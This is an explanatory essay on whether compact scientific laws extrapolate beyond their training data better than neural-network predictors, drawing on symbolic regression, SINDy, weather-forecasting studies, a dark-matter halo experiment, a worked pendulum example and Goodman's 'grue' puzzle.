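# Extrapolation beyond the training data: compact laws versus black-box scientific predictors

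## The claim that compact laws win outside the training data

Extrapolation means predicting what happens under conditions that a model's data did not cover. An engineer extrapolates when estimating how far a beam will bend under a load heavier than any tested, as does a climate scientist estimating rainfall in a world warmer than any on record. Either a compact law or a black-box predictor can be used to extrapolate. A compact law is a formula, or a small set of equations, with few adjustable constants, which a person can read and reason with. A black-box predictor is a learned model, usually a neural network, with many parameters that a person cannot read as a rule.

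Researchers fit compact laws and black-box predictors in much the same way, by adjusting numbers until the model's outputs match measurements. The range of conditions covered by those measurements is the training regime, and conditions they missed or barely covered are out-of-distribution. Inside the training regime, the black box usually has the smaller error, as expected given how many more numbers it has to adjust. Many scientists believe that the compact law has the smaller error outside it.

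### The reversal as a change of sign

Legibility is the degree to which a person can read off what a model predicts and why. Anyone who uses a legible model in place of the best available black box accepts some extra error, and that extra error is the accuracy cost of legibility. With $E$ for average error on some fixed measure, the cost inside and outside the training regime is

$$C_{\text{in}} = E_{\text{in}}^{\text{legible}} - E_{\text{in}}^{\text{black box}}, \qquad C_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{out}}^{\text{legible}} - E_{\text{out}}^{\text{black box}}.$$

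The reversal occurs when the legible model is less accurate than the black-box model inside the training data ($C_{\text{in}} > 0$) but more accurate outside it ($C_{\text{out}} < 0$).

Outside the training data, compact laws can come much closer to the accuracy of black boxes without beating them. *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning* (Muckley, Saal and colleagues, 2022) compared a straight-line fit on a single constructed input with two black boxes, a small neural network and a random forest (an average over many decision trees). The comparison used nine datasets, on subjects from the melting points of compounds to the weight of fish. On randomly chosen test cases, the lines had about twice the error of the black boxes. The study also sorted each dataset into clusters of similar cases and tested the models on clusters absent from training. On those clusters,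 the lines' error was only 5% higher on average, and they beat the black boxes on roughly 40% of the tasks.

That is a striking result for such crude models, but $C_{\text{out}}$ is still positive on average, though some individual tasks may well contain a reversal. The black boxes also ran on a software package's default settings, so they were probably not the best available. Muckley and colleagues kept the defaults deliberately, reasoning that tuning often improves accuracy inside the training regime but may reduce it outside.

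A reversal also doesn't mean the legible model predicts well. If a formula is off by 80% outside the training regime and a network is off by 90%, the formula has overtaken the network, but neither forecast is usable.

### Who makes the claim

The most direct advocates work on symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits data well. A typical program randomly combines building blocks such as addition, multiplication, logarithms and constants. It keeps the candidates that score best on accuracy and simplicity, then recombines those. The program outputs a list of formulas of growing complexity, and someone has to choose among them. In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) picked the formula at which the error fell most steeply for the complexity added (the maximum of $-\Delta \log(\text{error})/\Delta(\text{complexity})$).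 They describe algebraic expressions as usually compact and good at generalizing, and they report a reversal of their own, for a formula about dark matter.

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) is a close relative of symbolic regression that looks for differential equations. The analyst chooses a library of candidate terms ($x$, $xy$, $x^2$ and so on) and fits a weighted sum of them all to the measured rates of change. The standard algorithm sets every coefficient below a threshold to zero, refits the rest, and repeats until the set of remaining terms stops changing. *A unified sparse optimization framework to learn parsimonious physics-informed models from data* (Champion, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) argues that science and engineering need models with the fewest terms that describe the dynamics, and that neural networks "generally struggle with extrapolation".

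Steven Brunton and J. Nathan Kutz, who helped write that paper, later made the case more broadly. *Parsimony as the ultimate regularizer for physics-informed machine learning* (Kutz and Brunton, 2022) credits parsimony with enabling both extrapolation and generalization. But the parsimony can be in the choice of coordinates, in the governing equations, or in how those equations depend on parameters. Their main example is a deep-learning architecture designed to be parsimonious in all three. A parsimonious model in their sense can therefore contain a neural network, so evidence for their claim would only partly support the claim about compact laws.

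Defenders of physics-based weather forecasting make a similar-sounding argument, but about simulators rather than compact laws. These programs solve known equations, usually with fitted approximations for processes they cannot resolve. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) argues that learned forecasters essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas simulators rely on equations of physics. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhongwei Zhang describes the learned models as behaving "as if they had an implicit ceiling" at values already observed. His co-author Sebastian Engelke told the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (2026) that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather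 prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) disputes the finding that physics-based models do better on record-breaking extremes when forecasts give probabilities. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) also disputes it, though it grants the physical intuition that equations of atmospheric motion have no special boundary at a historical record.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a qualified version of this claim about Scientist AI, a system they propose. They expect its theories to generalize better than one large network because the theories would be succinct and would separate causes from effects.

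*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge* casts doubt on the preference for simple explanations, citing the success of highly complex models in protein folding and climate forecasting and the surprising benefits of models with more parameters than data points. If scientific models are usually wrong in some respect, a compact one isn't necessarily right outside its training data.

### Short, readable, and built on known physics

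Much of the confusion comes from treating three properties as one. In *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) examined what "interpretable" meant in sixteen works on equation discovery and symbolic regression. In all sixteen, it meant at least in part that the formula was short. In eight, it also meant that a reader could see how the formula behaves over a wide range of inputs, and in just two it meant that the formula's terms had a known physical meaning.

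Newton's law of gravitation has all three properties, which may be why it makes such a persuasive mascot. The force between two masses is $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, with a single constant $G$. Anyone can see that doubling the distance quarters the force, at any distance whatever. Most models are less tidy:

| Model | Short | Readable | Built on known physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's law of gravitation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
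| One-input line of Muckley and colleagues | Yes | Mostly | No; the search ignored physical units |
| Weather simulator with fitted cloud schemes | No | In parts | Yes, apart from the fitted schemes |
| Neural network trained on past weather | No | No | Only through its training data |

A short formula can still be hard to read. Rowan and Doostan reproduce a published formula for the energy stored in a stretched elastic material. It fits on one line but has eleven fitted constants, eight of them in powers and exponentials inside a logarithm, and few people could tell by looking at it how the energy changes when the stretch doubles.

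Readability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In a thought experiment, Rowan and Doostan imagine fitting the bending of a beam, $u$, to the applied force, $F$, and obtaining $u = \lambda_1 F - \lambda_2 F^2$ with both constants positive. Past $F = \lambda_1/(2\lambda_2)$, the formula predicts that the beam bends less as the force grows. An engineer would see that this is wrong and stop trusting the formula there. That is a real advantage over a black box, but it doesn't make the formula more accurate. Spotting the error also requires knowing about beams. If $F$ is hours of study and $u$ is a test score, the same curve could be an artefact or could reflect exhaustion, and we can't tell which from the algebra.

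The weather simulator is the most important case for interpreting the evidence, and it has fitted parts of its own that could also go wrong in new conditions. Schneider, Leung and Wills (2024), in *Optimizing climate models with process knowledge, resolution, and artificial intelligence*, explain that turbulence and cloud formation happen at scales too small for climate models to resolve for the foreseeable future. Modellers therefore use parameterizations, which are approximate rules for the combined effect of what the grid misses. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (2020) describes how modellers calibrate these rules, first one process at a time and then against constraints on the whole system, such as the balance of radiation at the top of the atmosphere.

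If such a simulator beats a neural network on record heat, the reason might be its equations of motion, its finer grid, or a difference in the starting data. The European simulator that Zhang and colleagues tested has a grid spacing of 0.1 degrees, compared with 0.25 degrees for the data behind the learned models. Compactness is an unlikely explanation, because although the equations are compact, the program that solves them is not, and nobody can get tomorrow's temperature from it without running it. To credit compactness, someone would have to show that a short model also beats the network.

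Known physics can also be built into a neural network. Cranmer and colleagues trained a network that computes an interaction for each pair of objects, adds up the interactions for each object, and then updates that object, which is how Newtonian forces work. This structure is an inductive bias, an assumption that determines how a model behaves where the data don't constrain it.

Even a weather network with no physics in its design gets some indirectly through its training data, so "physics against data" is a misleading description of the contest. Most such networks learn from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that merges observations with a physics-based simulator. The simulator forecasts the atmosphere a few hours ahead, the system corrects the forecast towards readings from stations, satellites and aircraft, and the cycle repeats through the decades. This produces estimates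 for places and times without measurements. The reanalysis most widely used for training is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, stress that the top-scoring learned forecasters depend on simulators for their training data and usually for their starting conditions too.

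### Three ways to be outside

In the simplest kind of extrapolation, a single variable goes outside its range in the training data, as when the force on the beam exceeds every force in the experiment.

A case can also combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way. An alloy might contain ordinary amounts of each of its metals and still be unlike any alloy in the training set. Muckley and colleagues test for something like this by holding out clusters of data, but a cluster can also fall outside the training range of some variable, so their results mix the two kinds of extrapolation.

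The most fundamental change is in the mechanism itself, so that the same inputs lead to a different outcome. Beucler and colleagues treat this as central to climate projection. Greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use alter how the atmosphere evolves from a given state, and a network that receives only that state cannot account for the change. They ask that models represent these influences explicitly enough for a user to vary each one independently.

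Which of these descriptions applies depends partly on the model's inputs. More carbon dioxide is a changed mechanism for a network without a carbon dioxide input, but only a larger value of a known variable for a radiation equation that includes the gas. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* mentions a learned component that was trained on the present climate and failed in a warmer one. Better inputs could repair it, such as the rate at which temperature falls with height instead of temperature itself, presumably because the warmer climate was closer to the training data in those inputs.

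It can be hard to tell whether a weather event is outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues counted a heat record whenever the temperature in one ERA5 grid cell exceeded every temperature in that cell for the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. They counted 162,751 such records in 2020 alone. But a record for May could be an ordinary temperature in the same cell in July, or somewhere further south in May, and a network trained on the whole globe has examples of both. Zhang and colleagues also cite the rain that fell on Dubai in 2024, which was unprecedented there. The learned model GraphCast still predicted it well, perhaps because the rain resembled past extremes from other regions.

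A local record can still differ from anything in the training data. Thirty-eight degrees in Siberia comes with a different sun angle, soil and circulation from thirty-eight degrees in Iraq, so a temperature that appears in the data can still occur in a new combination of conditions. Training periods also differ between systems. Van Velthoven and colleagues measured records against 1979–2021 for every system they compared, although the training data for some ended in 2018 or 2019. They note that the same record therefore lies at different distances from each system's training data.

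### What the different tests can settle

To show that a black-box model predicts better inside the training regime but a compact law predicts better outside it, a study needs the error of each model in each regime. Few kinds of test provide all four errors cleanly.

Equation-discovery experiments can test this claim, because the researcher controls the data and can run the formula and the network on the same cases. But the data often come from a short law that the researcher chose, so there was always a short answer to find. Success then shows that the search works, but it is much weaker evidence about whether some unexplained part of nature has a short law.

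Retraining a network without the strongest storms or floods isolates the effect of missing data, because everything else about the network can stay the same. The retraining cannot show that a compact law would have done better unless researchers run the same test on a compact law.

Forecasts of real weather records have the great advantage of testing models on the real atmosphere. But the record events may not be far outside the training data, and the black-box predictors are compared with a simulator rather than with a compact law alone.

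Simulations of warming can test models under changed mechanisms, which past observations mostly can't. Beucler and colleagues point out that data for many such conditions do not exist yet and that some never will. But the right answers in these tests come from another simulator, so a model that shares its assumptions has an advantage.

With proteins and atoms, researchers can check a black box's predictions against laboratory structures or detailed physical calculations. A large error shows that the black box fails on those cases, which gives one of the two terms in $C_{\text{out}}$. The other requires testing a legible model on the same cases.

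## Why models that agree on the data disagree beyond it

Suppose someone times a pendulum at lengths between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Infinitely many curves pass through the measured periods. Beyond 1.5 metres, some of those curves keep rising, some level off and some drop to zero. More timings in the same range would rule out some curves, but the remaining curves would still include every kind of continuation. A prediction for a two-metre pendulum therefore depends partly on an inductive bias. Compact laws and neural networks have different biases, so they can agree closely on the data and disagree beyond them.

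### Simplicity depends on vocabulary

In the 1950s, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman used an invented colour word, "grue", to raise a difficulty for ruling out the strange curves because they are more complicated. Chart (1997), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, defines something as grue if it is green and first observed before 1 January 2000, or blue and first observed on or after that date. At the end of 1999, every emerald on record was both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fitted the evidence equally well, but they implied different colours for the next emerald found.

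Grue seems more complicated than green only if green and blue are the basic words, because its definition then has to mention a date. The matching word "bleen" means blue for things observed before 2000 and green for things first observed later. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if observed before 2000, otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of green would mention a date. Symbolic regression depends on vocabulary in the same way, because the program measures a formula's length in the building blocks its user supplies. The formula $\sqrt{L}$ is very short if those include square roots, but a program that can only add and multiply cannot write it exactly at any length.

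Cohnitz and Rossberg (2024) conclude in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* that learning by induction requires a distinction between predicates we can project onto new cases and predicates we can't. Goodman based this distinction on entrenchment, trusting a term more the more often people had used it in past predictions. Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, thinks philosophers have neglected this approach. It seems sensible for physics, where square roots and inverse squares have a long history. But it doesn't favor shorter laws as such, and it offers little help in a field whose terms have no track record.

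In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved a similar result about learning algorithms, called the no-free-lunch theorem. If there are five inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and an algorithm sees the labels of three, the other two labels have four possible combinations. Whatever the algorithm guesses, it gets both labels right in one combination, one label right in two combinations, and neither right in the fourth, so on average it gets one of the two right. In general, all algorithms have the same average error on unseen inputs if every possible function counts equally.

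The functions found in nature presumably aren't distributed that way, since almost all of the functions in that average have no pattern. So compact laws or networks may still extrapolate better in practice, but the theorem implies that neither can have an advantage in general. Any advantage must come from a match between a model's bias and the part of the world it describes.

### What simplicity does for prediction

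For a narrower task, there is a good argument for simplicity. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories*, based theirs on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A family of curves with more adjustable constants can follow the noise in a particular dataset more closely, and that noise won't recur in the next dataset. Akaike worked out how much this flatters the fit. Let $\ell$ be the log-likelihood of the family's best-fitting curve, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the data, and let $k$ be the number of adjustable constants. The curve's estimated accuracy on new data is then

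$$\ell - k,$$

so an extra constant is worth including only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1. Forster and Sober use this against the traditional view that data give no guidance about the form of a curve.

However, Akaike's result applies only when the new data come from the same source as the old, which for the pendulum means more timings over the same range of lengths. It doesn't cover a pendulum of 15 metres, and it can't be used to choose between two curves that agree up to 1.5 metres and differ beyond that. This is a problem for the claim about compact laws, because the best-known mathematical defence of simplicity applies inside the training regime, where the compact law usually loses to the black box.

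### How a network continues past its data

A network's architecture and training also favour some continuations beyond the data over others. The best-understood case is a network of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. With one input, such a network's graph is a chain of finitely many straight segments, so the last one must continue forever.

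Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the straightening tends to happen close to the data. They start from a point $t\mathbf{v}$, at distance $t$ from the origin in the direction $\mathbf{v}$, and take a further step of size $h$ in the same direction. As $t$ grows, the change in the network's output approaches a straight line:

$$f\big((t+h)\mathbf{v}\big) - f(t\mathbf{v}) \;\to\; \beta_{\mathbf{v}}\, h .$$

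The slope $\beta_{\mathbf{v}}$ depends on the direction and on the training data, and the gap between the network's actual slope and $\beta_{\mathbf{v}}$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. The proof covers only two-layer networks of infinite width, trained with infinitely small steps. But Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths, and straight lines fitted the networks' predictions outside the training data with $R^2$ above 0.99.

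A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate correctly only if the true function is close to linear along each direction from the origin. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but succeeded on linear ones when the training data covered every direction. When the training data held one input fixed or restricted some inputs to one sign, errors were much larger even for a linear target.

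Networks built from other functions extrapolate differently. Those built from the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, extrapolated well when the target was also a tanh. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and all three fitted that range almost exactly. They describe the ReLU network as continuing at roughly $6x - 9$, which gives 27 at $x = 6$ instead of 36. A network of sigmoids, which flatten at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. One built from GELUs, a smoothed relative of the ReLU that is common in current language models, also eventually grew along straight lines.

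Some networks' predictions approach a constant instead of following a straight line. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments on eight datasets in which this happened to networks with many inputs as the inputs became less familiar. The constant was close to the single prediction that would best fit the training data. For large networks that rescale their internal signals, this result may be more relevant than the straight-line one. The behaviour is also harder to notice, because a typical-looking prediction raises less suspicion than an absurd one.

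A forecast that falls short of an extreme doesn't prove whether a model can extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a model that predicts the average of the possible outcomes will undershoot events selected for being extreme, even if it can extrapolate.

### A pendulum, extended in two directions

The textbook law for the period of a pendulum of length $L$ is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g},$$

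where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose that all the timings are for small swings and for lengths of 0.5 to 1.5 metres, and that the law and a ReLU network both fit them well. The aim is to predict the period of a 15-metre pendulum.

The law correctly gives 7.77 seconds. At 1.5 metres the period is 2.46 seconds and the curve rises by 0.82 seconds per metre. A network that continues along the tangent at that point gives $2.46 + 13.5 \times 0.82$, or about 13.5 seconds, which is 74% too long. A trained network's last segment wouldn't match the tangent exactly, but any straight continuation with a similar slope would miss by a similar amount.

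The compact law has predicted best so far, but not because it is compact. The line $T = 0.93 + 1.04L$ is also compact, with two constants, and stays within about 0.035 seconds of the true period throughout the training range, so someone using a hand-held stopwatch might not be able to tell it from the law. Yet at 15 metres it gives 16.5 seconds, which is worse than the network's prediction. Changing the network's input from $L$ to $\sqrt{L}$ fixes its extrapolation, because the function it has to learn is then a straight line, and continuing that line gives the right answer.

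Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment with objects that attract one another by gravity. Their network extrapolated poorly to unfamiliar masses and distances when its inputs were masses, positions and velocities. They then supplied each pair's mass and separation already combined as in Newton's inverse-square law. These inputs added no information, but the network now needed to learn only linear steps, and it extrapolated better.

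Suppose the length is still one metre, but the pendulum is released from 90 degrees, with the string horizontal. Gravity pulls the weight back in proportion to the sine of the angle. The law replaces the sine with the angle itself, which is very accurate for small swings. At 90 degrees the angle is 1.57 radians and its sine is 1, so the approximation overstates the pull by more than half. The real pendulum returns more slowly, with a period 1.18 times the law's value, so the law is about 15% too low.

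| Model fitted to short pendulums and small swings | 15 m, small swing | 1 m, 90-degree swing |
|---|---|---|
| True period | 7.77 s | 2.37 s |
| Pendulum law | 7.77 s | 2.01 s |
| ReLU network continuing along its tangent | about 13.5 s | about 2.01 s |
| ReLU network with $\sqrt{L}$ as its input | about 7.77 s | about 2.01 s |
| Straight line in $L$ | 16.5 s | 1.97 s |

The network does no worse than the law on the wide swing, so there is no reversal in that direction. None of these models includes the angle, and there was no reason in the timings to add it, because at a swing of 10 degrees it changes the period by only about 0.2%. Whether the law extrapolates therefore depends on the direction, and several well-known scientific laws broke down because conditions changed in the wrong direction.

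### Dynamical systems observed from one side

The pendulum law gives one number, but many scientific models describe how a system changes from moment to moment, and researchers would like to learn such models from recordings. Some systems can settle into more than one long-run behaviour depending on where they start, like a marble on a tray with two dents. The starting points that lead to the same behaviour form a basin of attraction. A recording from one basin may never pass through another, so using it to predict what happens there is a form of extrapolation.

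*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) proves two theorems about this situation. One concerns SINDy, a method that builds a differential equation by selecting a few terms from a library. If the library contains the right terms, a single recording from one basin is usually enough to determine the system's behaviour in all the others. The exception is a recording whose values all satisfy an algebraic equation. If every recorded point lies on the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$, for example, fitting cannot distinguish the term $x^2 + y^2$ from the constant 1. For this reason, in one of the paper's examples with two closed orbits, SINDy recovered the right equations from the inner orbit but failed on the outer one.

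The other theorem concerns models flexible enough to represent any smooth system. Infinitely many of them reproduce the observed basin perfectly but have an error above some fixed amount elsewhere. Neither more data from the same basin nor a different training objective can rule them out.

Göring and colleagues also ran experiments, because a theorem about which models exist doesn't determine which one training will find. They trained three common kinds of black box on the Duffing oscillator, a simple system with two resting points, each with a basin of starting states that lead to it. The training data was four recordings from one basin. Across 50 training runs for each kind, the models matched the basin they were trained on and generally failed on the other. The same architectures learned both basins almost perfectly when the data included both, so they had enough capacity.

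The next experiment, which I think is the most revealing, started with networks that already predicted both basins correctly and continued training them on data from only one.

Error on the other basin rose about twentyfold, while error on the retained basin hardly changed. Training had made the networks unlearn something true because keeping it did not improve their fit to the remaining data.

Göring and colleagues trace part of the failure to a preference for simplicity. Before training, networks of the kind they studied tend to have a single resting point, and the settings that produce richer behaviour make training almost impossible. A bias towards simple functions often helps a network predict new data from the same source, but here it favours models with one resting point when the real system has more than one.

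SINDy's success also depends heavily on its library of candidate terms. The Duffing equations contain a cubic term, and when the researchers left it out of the library, the recovered equations were accurate only near the data, at best. A huge library isn't safe either, because with enough terms many different equations fit the same recording. According to Göring and colleagues, a library that fails even on the training data is probably missing something important. For systems like the climate or the brain, they expect polynomial terms to be a convenient simplification at best.

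These results don't demonstrate a full reversal. SINDy loses no accuracy inside the training regime when it has the right library, but with the wrong library its accuracy outside that regime isn't guaranteed.

Networks can gain some of the benefit of sparse equations. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an external setting, such as the strength of heating, pushes a system past a tipping point. In many textbook models, such a setting enters only one or two terms of the equations. An ordinary network lets it affect almost everything, and small spurious effects grow as the setting moves outside the training range. Trede and colleagues penalised those extra connections and trained networks on a simple model of atmospheric convection, using only settings at which the motion settles down.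 The penalised and ordinary networks performed about equally well on that range, but only the penalised ones reproduced the chaotic motion that begins at stronger heating.

The penalised network is still a black box with many parameters, so its advantage came from one correct assumption about structure, not from being short. The method also needs a value for the network's internal setting beyond the training range. The researchers get this value by fitting an algebraic function to the learned values and extrapolating. They acknowledge that real systems may not satisfy their assumptions about how settings enter the equations.

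### What a forecaster has to assume

In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) try to measure how much an assumption about a function limits disagreement beyond the data. They take all pairs of functions in a given class that agree everywhere on the data, and find the largest possible gap between two such functions at a distance $\delta$ beyond it. For straight lines the gap is zero, because a line's values on the data fix it everywhere. For functions whose slope never exceeds $L$ in size, the gap is $2L\delta$, since one function can rise at the maximum rate while the other falls at that rate. For functions only known to keep rising, the gap has no limit.

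That last result looks discouraging, because scientists are often confident only that one quantity increases with another. Shen and Meinshausen showed that the problem can be avoided if the noise enters the model differently. The usual model, $Y = g(X) + \eta$, adds the noise $\eta$ to the outcome, while theirs, $Y = g(X + \eta)$, adds it to the input. For example, if the recorded length of a pendulum is sometimes 10 centimetres too short, some timings labelled 1.5 metres really come from 1.6 metres. The spread of periods at the edge of the data therefore contains information about longer pendulums. They proved that if $g$ is strictly increasing or decreasing and the noise has no upper or lower limit, the full distribution of outcomes within the range of the data determines the distribution everywhere. With noise added to the outcome, the same assumptions leave the uncertainty infinite.

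In a test on air-quality data, networks predicted one pollutant from another after training on only the lowest quarter of the predictor's values. Beyond that range, the predictions of networks trained in the usual way diverged widely, and those of deeper networks diverged more. Networks with the same architecture, trained to match the whole distribution under the shifted-input model, stayed accurate for some distance before drifting. Neither kind of network is a compact law, so the improvement came entirely from the shifted-input assumption and the training that uses it.

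Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, sort the available assumptions into three groups. A researcher can assume a formula that holds everywhere, a general property such as smoothness or periodicity, or a known mechanism. Their own proposal belongs to the second group: the function is no more extreme outside the data than inside. In the simplest version, the slope beyond the data stays between the smallest and largest slopes within it. If the data end at $b$, then for any $x$ beyond $b$

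$$f(b) + (x-b)\,s_{\min} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; f(b) + (x-b)\,s_{\max}.$$

This approach is attractive because it gives a range instead of a single guess, and the range widens with distance from the data, where the data give less guidance. In one simulation, a straight-line fit had almost the same error on two datasets (0.31 and 0.30) but extrapolated well only on the one where the truth was a line. The ranges covered the truth in both.

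The pendulum shows what happens when such an assumption fails. Between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, the slope of the period falls from 1.42 to 0.82 seconds per metre. This gives bounds of 13.5 and 21.6 seconds for a 15-metre pendulum, but the true period is 7.77 seconds. The bounds fail because the slope keeps falling as the pendulum gets longer and soon drops below any value in the data. Pfister and Bühlmann state that the bounds hold only for functions that satisfy their condition. But someone with only the timings couldn't check that condition or the square-root law.

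### When a formula has the right form

Rocha and colleagues propose that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its representation is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. This means that the representation's parts and operations correspond to the mechanism's on every admissible input. They separately require that the model can represent the true function and that the data determine which of the functions it can represent is the true one. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but if it is trained on only three teeth, it won't produce the other forty-seven. It can learn $|x|$ from data on both sides of the corner and then extrapolate with almost no error, because that function consists of two straight lines.

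The criterion of structural equivalence is useful because it doesn't inherently favour formulas over networks, but taken literally it seems too strict. The pendulum law neglects the swing angle, so it isn't structurally equivalent to a real pendulum even at a swing of 5 degrees, where it is off by about 0.05%. It still extends to a length of 15 metres with the same error, because it has the right dependence on length and the error from neglecting the angle stays small. Most useful laws are probably like this. The criterion is also hard to apply in advance, since anyone who knew the true mechanism would have little need to learn it from data.

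According to the theory, then, a law extrapolates when its form is right, or nearly right, for the new regime. A law's shortness is evidence about its form because there are far fewer short formulas than long ones, so a short formula with a single constant is unlikely to match precise measurements over a wide range by luck. The evidence is weaker if the measurements are rough, if the range is narrow, or if a program tried millions of formulas before finding one that fitted. Timings accurate to a millisecond would have ruled out the straight line in $L$ at once, but not the square root.

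Even perfect timings at every length would not show how a pendulum behaves on wide swings, because the angle never varied enough to change the period noticeably. We know from the derivation that the formula fails for wide swings, because it replaces the sine of the angle with the angle itself, and we can work out when that approximation becomes inaccurate. If a symbolic regression program found the same formula from the timings alone, its users would not learn this limit from it.

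## Experiments with equations recovered from data

The clearest reversal on record comes from cosmology. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, and it gathers into clumps called halos. Cranmer and colleagues tried to predict how dense the surroundings of a halo are from the positions, velocities and masses of the halos nearby. They measured this by the density contrast,

$$\delta = \frac{\rho - \langle\rho\rangle}{\langle\rho\rangle},$$

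where $\rho$ is the density of matter around the halo and $\langle\rho\rangle$ is the average density. A contrast of 0 means average surroundings, and a contrast of 1 means twice the average. Nobody knew an exact formula linking $\delta$ to the neighbouring halos.

### A formula extracted from a network

The data came from one simulation of the universe, with 215,854 halos. The researchers linked all halos within about 150 million light years of each other and trained a graph network on the resulting graph. The network represents the interaction between each linked pair as a list of numbers, called a message. A final step uses a halo's own properties and the sum of its messages to make a prediction.

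Each message had room for 100 numbers, but the training penalised large values, and in the end only one of the 100 carried any information. This made it practical to extract a formula. A symbolic regression program didn't have to search for one expression covering dozens of neighbours at once. It needed only a short formula for the message and another for the final step. After refitting the constants, the researchers had

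$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3 M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\,|\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_j|)^{C_7}},$$

where $M$ is a halo's mass, $\mathbf{r}$ is its position and the seven $C$s are constants. Heavier neighbours contribute more, and distant ones contribute less. The formula's average error was 0.088, against 0.121 for a formula that the researchers had designed by hand from the total mass nearby.

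To test extrapolation, the whole procedure was repeated without the 20% of halos that had a density contrast above 1. The extracted formula had the same form as the one from the full dataset.

| Average absolute error | Halos used for fitting ($\delta \le 1$) | Withheld halos ($\delta > 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |
| Accuracy cost of the formula | +0.0177 (28% worse) | −0.0528 (37% better) |

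The formula's error rose by 10% outside the training regime, while the network's more than doubled. This reversed their ranking, on a problem with no previously known formula. But the result comes from one simulation, one data split and one kind of network.

The network's 28% lead would probably be smaller on new halos of ordinary density, because both errors in the first column were measured on the halos used to fit the models. A network with hundreds of thousands of parameters can partly memorise those halos, but a formula with seven constants can't.

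The split is also unusual because the researchers chose which halos to withhold by the value being predicted rather than by the inputs. The training data contained no contrast above 1, but the masses and distances around the withheld halos may well have been similar to those in training. This test differs from predicting the motion of a pendulum longer than any in the data, and the result might not carry over to a simulation with heavier halos, for example.

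The formula's two errors, weighted by the number of halos, average about 0.083, which is lower than its error of 0.088 when the researchers fitted it to every halo. Fitting to all the data should give an error at least as low on that data, so either the fitting was imperfect or the two figures come from different samples. The discrepancy is nearly a third of the gap inside the training regime but far too small to explain the gap outside it.

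### Benchmarks with test points outside the fitted range

Most of the other evidence comes from benchmarks, in which researchers pick a formula, generate data from it and check whether a program can recover it. In *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression*, Morales and Sheppard (2025) used 13 formulas with two to four variables. For each formula, the programs received 10,000 noise-free points from a limited range, such as −5 to 5, and were tested on points just outside that range, such as −10 to −5 and 5 to 10.

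SeTGAP extracts formulas from a neural network by training it on the data and then querying it while varying one input at a time. A second network, trained beforehand on synthetic formulas, proposes a shape for the effect of each input, and a search merges these shapes into one formula. In its developers' tests on 13 problems, with ten runs each, SeTGAP found the right form in all 130 runs. On every problem, its formulas had a much smaller average error outside the training range than the networks they came from.

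The other six formula-finding programs did much worse. PySR, a widely used genetic search, found the right form in 57 of 130 runs, and E2E found it in 7. The plain neural network had a smaller average error outside the range than the formula-finding program in 34 of the 76 available pairings of a problem with one of these six programs. The table shows the mean squared errors for four of the problems. It includes results for uDSR, which combines neural networks with genetic search.

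| True formula | Neural network | SeTGAP | PySR | uDSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_0 \log(x_1^4)$ | 240 | 0.00009 | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| $5.5 + (1 - x_0/4)^2 + \sqrt{x_1 + 10}\,\sin(x_2/5)$ | 31 | 0.08 | 99 | 1,320 |
| $\log(2x_1 + 1) - \log(4x_0^2 + 1)$ | 0.06 | 0.000003 | 779 | 11 |
| $\sqrt{x_0}\,\log(x_1^2)$ | 1.4 | 0.0000009 | 2.7 | 147,000 |

The runs behind these averages varied widely. On the last problem, PySR's ten runs had a mean error of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 8.16, which is what one run at about 27 and nine near zero would give. So a typical PySR formula beat the network on that problem, but an occasional one was far worse. A researcher running a benchmark can see which formula failed, but a scientist with no data outside the training range would have a harder time telling.

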